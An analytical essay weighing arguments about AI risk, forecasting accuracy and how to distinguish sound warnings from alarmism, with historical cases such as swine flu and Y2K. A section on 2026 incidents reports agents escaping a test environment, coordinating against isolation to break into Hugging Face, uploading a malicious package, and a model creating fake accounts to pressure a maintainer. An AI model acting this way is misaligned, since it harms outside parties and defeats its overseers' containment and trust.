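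Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies sometimes compete by cutting corners on safety, but they think regulators know how to deal with this. In the nineteenth century, boiler explosions killed thousands of people on American steamboats. Congress brought in federal inspectors and licensed engineers in 1852, and deaths fell sharply. However, Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Rival armies have no government above them that can inspect them all, as steamboat owners did.

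"AI as Normal Technology" favours making society resilient over relying on non-proliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on downloadable models. The paper argues that these limits get harder to enforce as the cost of a given capability falls, and that they concentrate power in a few companies. A society that relies on them may also have no defences ready when a model leaks. Defences outside the model can work even when nothing in a request reveals misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for a sales campaign or a fraud, but a spam filter or a bank can still stop the fraud.

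This argument is strong for common harms like fraud but weaker for harms that a single user could cause. A hospital has to buy an AI system, test it and train its staff, while a criminal needs only one copy and nobody's approval. Slow adoption limits harms that grow with the number of users, such as mass unemployment, but it doesn't limit a cyberattack. The attack can even do more damage if the hospital is slow to adopt AI for its defence. Limits on who has a model can give the hospital time to build that defence, so resilience and non-proliferation often work better together.

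Governance is part of what slows adoption. Hospitals, for example, are cautious partly because of regulators, insurers and courts. If governments relaxed their rules to keep up with a rival, adoption would speed up. The prediction of slow adoption therefore assumes that some of the institutions Harari expects to fail will keep working.

Others have replied that adoption is already faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Scott Alexander argued in 2025 that many doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their employers. By contrast, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel sees nothing unusual in how people are taking up these tools, and calls the process "boring even" in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026).

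Narayanan restated the theory at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he says the theory is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it", and he thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

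In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.

Whether a doubling leads to a discontinuity depends mainly on whether the effect builds on itself. Suppose AI's abilities take 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit into 60 months, unless chips or electricity ran short. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, AI would keep improving but at a falling rate. Evidence from one company over about a year can't show which case is closer to the truth.

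### How good have the forecasts been?

The forecasting record is the best evidence about the pace of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
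| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
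| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were more optimistic than most but still much too low. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI most. AI experts did better. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

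Some of the error came from expecting scores to rise by a fixed amount when they were doubling at a steady rate. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4%. A forecaster who expects another two points each period will predict 12% after four more periods, but a score that keeps doubling will reach 64%.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, AI produced a computer-checked solution to one of these problems. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

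AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of the five forecasts it has settled as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would soon make radiologists obsolete. This seems to contradict Todd, but the site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions and counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss. Company leaders can also expect advances too soon even if most other people expect them too late, which is roughly what Todd found.

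For most of the field's history, enthusiasts also predicted advances much too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look wise in 2026 even if the same habit would have made them look foolish in 1978, so 18 months of good predictions are limited evidence of judgement.

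The last row of the table fits the gradualists' view, but it doesn't show whether they or their opponents are right, because Todd, who expected fast progress, also wrote that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment while working on a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days investigating at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents had taken part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Early accounts had described only one. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none could have achieved alone.

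Some headlines called the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejects the word in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He says the agent did what someone had asked it to do, and adds, "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically."

Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its staff had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

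The finding is somewhat reassuring, though Anthropic was judging its own products. It also leaves out a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. Anthropic called the model's behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

Woodward is probably right that the OpenAI agent didn't rebel, but a machine can be dangerous without rebelling. In Bostrom's story, an AI destroys humanity to make paperclips because it pursues the goal it was given much further than its makers intended. Reason's reviewer dismisses the story partly by arguing that no company would release a single-goal product without testing it. But in 2026 the harm happened during testing, before anyone had released the models.

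The incidents also weaken the case that slow adoption limits harm, since no customer had adopted these models when they broke into other people's systems. But they were far from catastrophic. The models were doing hacking exercises, and the ones at Anthropic had been told that their targets weren't real. Those models showed poor judgement about whether to believe that, but no wish to harm anyone. Estimating how often such failures happen would also require a count of similar tests that went well.

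### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, observes that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry warns that it will kill everyone. He thinks the companies know that attention brings investment. A warning that a product could end the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful.

Talk of inevitability excuses company leaders from responsibility, as Harari complained, and it can serve companies more directly by giving voters little reason to ask for rules. But some of the industry's leaders evidently think rules could make a difference. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were among the backers of a political fund of more than $100 million that opposed strict regulation of AI. They might answer that rules would slow American companies without affecting the rest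 of the world. That would be a reason to oppose rules in one country, but it would not show that the technology is unstoppable.

A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. The warnings have also created legal trouble for the companies, since chatbot subscribers are suing four of them over their leaders' public support for a slowdown. Tobacco companies, by contrast, spent decades denying that their product was deadly.

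Some of the people giving warnings have risked their own money to stay free to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the requirement.

People can welcome reassurance as much as doom. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and its writer admits to wanting this too. Some critics of the industry dislike the essay for another reason. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) objects to the word "normal". Calling AI normal can make its adoption sound settled, even in places such as schools that could still refuse it.

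### From capability to catastrophe

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman used to side with the sceptics, but in November 2026 he explained why he had changed his mind. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) asks readers to choose between experts who sound reasonable but keep getting the future wrong and experts who sound insane but keep getting it right.

Bregman's main example of a reasonable-sounding sceptic is the writer Ed Zitron. According to Bregman, the engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found that all but one were wrong. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu notes that Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew 22% that year and another 22% the next. In 2022, Luu had also checked the predictions of well-known futurists and found them generally wrong, so sceptics are not the only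 ones with a bad record.

Bregman's best example against the view that the warnings are overstated is Kokotajlo. In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks by themselves, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Both have happened. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote and published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which an AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills most of humanity.

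Bregman says AI is running five months ahead of that scenario, citing a November update from the AI Futures Project. In October Todd cited an earlier update from the same group, which put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The group is assessing its own forecast, and the pace varies by indicator. For instance, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year in September 2026, while the largest AI company in the scenario was earning $38 billion.

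Even if the scenario is right about pace, a catastrophe requires more than capable AI. Suppose AI, or somebody using it, must also turn against people, and safeguards must fail. With invented chances of 50% for very capable AI arriving soon and 30% for each of the other two conditions, the risk is 4.5%. If Kokotajlo's record persuades a reader to raise the 50% to 90%, the risk rises to 8.1%. That is a large increase, but the result still depends heavily on the two 30% estimates, for which his record provides little evidence.

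Bregman limits his praise to what these forecasters have said about capabilities. People who understood how AI would improve may well also understand how it could fail. The break-ins of 2026 give this some support, since AI safety researchers had long warned that models would cheat to reach a goal, and that is broadly what happened. But a model cheating on a test is much weaker evidence that AI will kill billions of people. *AI 2027* also has an alternative ending in which the leading laboratory slows down and people keep control, so it does not present catastrophe as the automatic result of capability.

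Bregman's choice also leaves out people who accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt the predicted consequences. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) suspects that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven, and change more gradual than believers expect. He admits that none of the arguments for this is conclusive, and he thinks they can show only that the believers are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

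However, speed matters a great deal to institutions. Williams cites METR's estimates of the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, or every three to four months since 2024. It grows about 3.3-fold a year at the older rate and 8- to 16-fold at the newer one.

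Legislators work slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them later, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. But in June 2026 the US government used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Institutions seem to react much faster when they already have the legal powers they need, which is a reason to create such powers before anyone is sure they will be necessary.

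People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree that society needs a plan. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, maintain that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. But when Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize, in November 2026, they disagreed less sharply than the host had expected. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Both thought society needed a plan that made sense, though they also differed over how well future AI would treat people and how much comfort to take from current models mostly seeming nice.

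*Do we really need to panic about AI?* (Foster, 2026) replies to a video version of Bregman's essay, in which Bregman tells viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety groups and talk to other people. Foster finds it absurd to announce the possible end of the world and then recommend phoning a senator. The mismatch is real, but it doesn't show that Bregman is wrong about the danger. If the danger comes from a race, one person can't end the race, and most of what that person can usefully do is help bring about a rule that binds everyone in it.

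## How can justified concern be told from alarmism?

In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated about 70,000 people from the area around La Soufrière, a volcano that had begun to rumble and throw out ash. The evacuation lasted months, and the large eruption that some scientists feared never came. Nine years later, officials in Colombia had a map showing that mudflows from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz could bury the town of Armero, but they did not evacuate it in time, and about 23,000 people died. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, people later judged the Guadeloupe evacuation justified, while the failure in Colombia drew lasting criticism.

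A warning is alarmist if its strength, or the remedy it proposes, goes beyond what the evidence and the stakes justify. That depends on what people could have known when they gave the warning, so a false alarm (a warning of harm that would not have come) can still be reasonable.

### Warnings that will probably prove empty

Suppose engineers tell a town that its dam has a 2% chance of failing, which would cause a loss of 1,000. Strengthening the dam costs 5 and halves the chance, so the work reduces the expected loss from 20 to 10. The town is right to spend the 5, even though after 98 in 100 such warnings the dam would hold if nobody did anything.

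If a hundred towns get this warning and all act, they spend a total of 500 and suffer one disaster on average instead of two, though nobody can tell afterwards which town the work saved.

More generally, let p be the chance of the harm, L the loss, r the share of the risk that a measure removes and C its cost. The measure is worth taking when

p × r × L > C.

For the dam, the two sides are equal when p, the chance of failure, is 1%. Anyone who dismisses the engineers must therefore show that the chance is below 1%, which is much harder than showing that the dam will probably hold.

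The rule works badly when people have to guess the probability. Engineers can study how often similar dams have failed, but there are no earlier superintelligences to study. If one expert guesses 0.5% and another 5%, the expected saving is 2.5 or 25, so the work is worth doing on the second guess but not on the first. Giving a range shows whether the decision depends on which guess is right. If the guesses ran from 2% to 5%, the town should do the work whichever expert was right.

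The rule also fails if L is infinite, because any chance above zero then justifies any precaution. Bostrom made fun of this in a 2009 dialogue in which an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward the next day. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, but the mugger only has to name a reward big enough to outweigh the doubt. Nor can the rule choose between remedies when losses are infinite. Pausing AI might prevent extinction by AI, and hastening it might prevent extinction by some other cause, so both would have infinite value. A sensible defence is to ignore chances that no evidence supports, though it is hard to say how much evidence is enough.

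The remedy may also be dangerous. If the work on the dam had a 1% chance of causing the same flood, that would add an expected loss of 10 and cancel the saving. Irreversible remedies need particular care, because a town that waits a year may learn that it never needed them. Bostrom's surveillance system is an example, since a tyrant who inherited it might never lose power. But some dangers are irreversible too, such as the release of a dangerous model that anyone can copy, and waiting to learn more may then be the greater risk.

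### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with unknown probabilities through the precautionary principle, which roughly means "better safe than sorry". *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) compares a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version, from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin, calls for precautions even where science has not established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

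Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risk forbids every choice. A ban on nuclear reactors, for example, may mean more coal smoke. Likewise, one government could invoke precaution to pause AI, while another could invoke it to build AI before a rival does.

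Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value gains, and they tend to think of nature as harmless. They give more attention to vivid dangers, such as air crashes, than to heat waves. They think about how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is, or they forget that a rule has side effects.

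This is a strong objection to the Wingspread version but hardly applies to the Rio version, which only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Sunstein himself accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation. In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a stronger principle by limiting it to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is realistic and unacceptable, and people would lose little that they care about by playing safe. Mirror bacteria fit these conditions well, but advanced AI fits them less well because people could lose a great deal by going without it.

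In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, Sunstein (2005) instead recommends balancing costs against benefits. This is essentially the rule for the dam, and it needs the same probabilities. In his book *Laws of Fear*, also published in 2005, Sunstein accepted a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, so he and his critics disagree less than one would expect from the titles.

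### How often past alarms were false

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation, then compared each case with the latest scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was not real.

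| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner's study is good evidence that lists of supposed false alarms are unreliable, but poor evidence of how often warnings in general are false, because it covers only cases that critics had already picked out, mostly in a few books. Its definition of a false alarm also leaves out some that nearly everyone would call false. The claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children, but it doesn't count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. A few of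 the study's verdicts are debatable too. It lists the flavouring MSG as a real risk, while the US Food and Drug Administration considers it safe in food. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

The 1976 swine flu case shows how a reasonable warning can lead to a doubtful remedy. That January, a new flu strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the flu of 1918, and experts believed new strains had always led to major epidemics. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country for $135 million. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, the plan was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%.

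The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine, and it seemed to raise their risk of a rare nerve disease from less than one in a million to between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The advisory committee hardly discussed this, reportedly because some members thought distribution would take too long. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, who had mild symptoms or none, and a study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. The programme's director said officials had reconsidered the programme three times, but they stopped it only in December, after reports of 107 cases of the nerve disease.

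Allan Mazur, a sociologist, found a much higher share of false alarms than Hansen and Tickner did. He examined 31 public controversies over technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had listed without knowing how they would end. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. Mazur's count is probably a better guide to the odds that a warning is valid, though it covers only one period and only warnings that became famous.

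Mazur's sample included both kinds of warning, so he could compare them. Warnings more often proved true when they reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity made no difference, so hype is weak evidence either way. The pattern has exceptions, such as *Silent Spring*, the 1962 warning about pesticides that Rachel Carson wrote as a journalist and citizen.

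### Ehrlich's famines and the panic over radio

The biologist Paul Ehrlich was a recognised scientist, but his best-known warning was badly wrong. *The Population Bomb* (1968) began, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over," and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million people that decade, while new varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests. Ehrlich could not fairly say that his warning had prevented the disaster, because he had written that the famines would come despite any crash programme begun at that point.

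Alarm about population, of which Ehrlich's book was only one part, also led to some terrible remedies. India sterilised more than eight million people in 1976–77, many of them under coercion. Sterilisation is very hard to reverse if the forecast behind it turns out to be wrong.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would not become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If their combined price, adjusted for inflation, was higher after ten years, Simon would pay the difference. All five prices fell in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon was partly lucky, because researchers later calculated that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900. Metal prices are also a poor measure of whether people are starving. Still, the bet required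 both men to say in advance what would count against them, which few people who argue about the future do.

Worries about new media seldom get such a clear result. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Similar fears had met the novel, and later met comic books, television and video games before they reached social media. Amy Orben, a psychologist, finds a cycle with four stages:

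1. The public begins to worry about a technology.
2. Politicians share the worry and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology.
4. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to it.

The belief that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop helps to start the cycle. Orben cites a study in which 53% of policymakers agreed with this view. People who hold it easily come to see a new device as either a saviour or a menace.

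Orben's account does not show that every worry about a new technology is a panic. In her account, evidence rarely settled the old fears, and people mostly moved on to new ones. Her examples also concern children's leisure rather than pathogens or weapons. She does not think that technology companies should be left alone, either. According to the University of Cambridge, she and a colleague have since argued that research on online technologies, including AI, moves too slowly for governments to hold those companies to account.

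### When prevention makes a warning look false

In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might mistake 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent at least $300 billion on repairs. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people decided the danger had been a hoax. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) still lists the bug among failed warnings.

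When a predicted disaster does not happen, people may have prevented it or the danger may have been imaginary, and the outcome alone does not show which. People sometimes call this the prevention paradox. It also lets anyone whose prediction was wrong claim that the warning prevented the disaster. To tell the two cases apart, one can look at what people found while they were preparing and what happened to those who did not prepare.

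Programmers found and fixed many real Y2K faults before 2000, and some they missed did harm. A British hospital's computer got mothers' ages wrong and gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But countries that prepared late and cheaply, such as Italy, also had few serious problems. They could use repairs that American companies had already paid for, and some relied less on old software, so their experience doesn't prove that other countries wasted their money. It does suggest that owners could have left many unimportant systems alone until they failed. The programmers were right about the bug, but the people who predicted a collapse of civilisation would probably have been wrong even if the world had prepared less.

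Warnings about the ozone layer are easier to judge because scientists could measure the harmful gases before and after the Montreal Protocol. If governments act on warnings about AI, those warnings will be harder to judge unless the governments record the faults they find.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Mazur lists lost credibility as one of the harms of a false alarm. Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, had eight false alarms in four years. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren went off and found that nobody was coming.

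Research on tornadoes is less clear about whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so if false alarms simply made people stop listening, hardly anyone would take shelter. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that from 1986 to 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with higher false-alarm rates. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Respondents generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

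In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people, within a month of a real tornado warning, how they had responded. The county's false-alarm rate helped predict their behaviour, though it did not predict how many false alarms they thought they had experienced. False alarms therefore probably do make people less responsive to warnings in some places, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

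The wording of a warning also seems to matter. In a University of Washington experiment described by PreventionWeb, false alarms made people less willing to follow weather advice. The same research found that warnings work best when they include a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Someone who hears "30%" has less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) similarly concludes that false alarms generally do little damage if people understand the basis for the warning.

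False reassurance also reduces trust. In an online experiment described in Nautilus, people spent points to protect themselves against bad seasons. Compared with people who got more accurate forecasts, those who got frequent false alarms spent less on protection, while those whose forecasts often missed a bad season spent more because they no longer believed forecasts of a safe one.

These studies concern one agency that repeats the same kind of warning and soon learns whether it was right. Their results may not apply well to warnings about AI, which come from many people who disagree with one another and sometimes involve forecasts that span decades.

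### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief who warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001, looked for ways to recognise a good warning in advance. In *Warnings* (2017), he and R. P. Eddy studied experts whom officials had ignored before disasters such as Hurricane Katrina. They called these experts Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Their checklist, the Cassandra Coefficient, covers the person who warns, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics, according to the Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke says a true Cassandra is a recognised expert, relies on data, and invites other experts to prove the data wrong.

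These are good qualities, but Clarke and Eddy mostly chose their cases after the disasters had happened. Suppose 1,000 recognised experts with data each warn of something different and 20 prove right. A book about those 20 would include only recognised experts with data, although 98% of the experts with those qualities were wrong. To learn whether a quality helps, one has to count how often it appears in false alarms too, as Mazur did.

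Many of the factors on the checklist, such as an off-putting personality or the lack of any precedent for the event, also explain why officials ignore a warning, but they are little help in judging whether it is true. When Bayesian Investor tried the checklist on several other warnings, the result each time was "maybe".

Clarke told the audience at MIT that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. He was following the climate scientist James Hansen, who has all the qualities on Clarke's list. Even 6 metres by 2075 would have required an average rise of about 10 centimetres a year from 2017, more than twenty times the rate at the time. The forecast could still come true if ice sheets melt faster later, but Hansen's expertise is not enough to make it likely.

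### A short test

The cases suggest five questions to ask about any warning:

1. Does it explain, step by step, how the harm would come about?
2. Does it include a claim that could turn out to be wrong, preferably by a certain date?
3. Does it give a probability, or at least a range?
4. Is the remedy in proportion, counting what it would cost if the warning is wrong?
5. Do the people who give the warning change their minds when the evidence changes?

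Nobody has tested these questions on a large sample of true and false warnings, so they are more useful for deciding what to check than for scoring a warning. Ehrlich would do well on the first two questions and badly on the next two. Ford's vaccine programme would do worst on the last.

A person may have good reasons for not revising a view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute now called MIRI, has warned for many years that superintelligence would kill everyone. Lawfare observes that his pessimism has stayed the same since 2022 while AI has changed a great deal, and Asterisk's *More Was Possible* says that he and his co-author, Nate Soares, are "persistently unable to update their priors". They could answer that we can learn little from today's models about a far more capable one. But then they should be able to say what evidence, available before any catastrophe, would make them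 less worried.

Harari explains the mechanism of the race well, and game theory supports his explanation. He says less about how AI would go from influencing people to ruling them, though his account of finance is a start. Some of his claims could be proved wrong, such as his forecast that nobody will understand the financial system by about 2040, but his claim about wisdom can't be tested this way, and he rarely gives probabilities. His smaller remedies, such as forbidding AI to pass as human, would require little sacrifice and be easy to repeal, so they are justified even if he greatly overestimates the danger. Giving up the race to superintelligence would require far more sacrifice, and a warning much vaguer than his would not justify it.

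The founders of Mechanize, who hold that the future of AI is "already written", also name a clear mechanism, which is competition. But as Drago objected, it is hard to see what could refute their claim. "Already written" also implies a probability of 100%, which the historical evidence can't support. One of the founders, Ege Erdil, gives odds on when very advanced AI will arrive, and he and his colleagues could also give odds on whether governments could hold it back for, say, twenty years. Their proposal to hasten full automation fails the question about proportion. It would bring the benefits forward by some years if automation is coming anyway, but if they are wrong about that, it could use up the time in which people might have chosen something else.

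People who dismiss the danger need to answer the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor do fairly well. They explain why adoption should be slow and propose defences that would be useful in any case, and Narayanan, restating their argument, names a development that would prove them wrong. Someone who says only that the companies are hyping their products answers none of the five questions. Ed Zitron made claims that could be proved false, and nearly all of those that Dan Luu checked were false.

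Dismissive writers also tend to call a catastrophe unlikely without giving a probability, as if that were enough to dismiss it. In the dam example, the work is justified unless the probability is below 1%, or below 0.1% if the possible loss is ten times as large and the work costs the same. A sceptic who privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% may be right to call it improbable, but that chance is high enough to justify the cheaper precautions.
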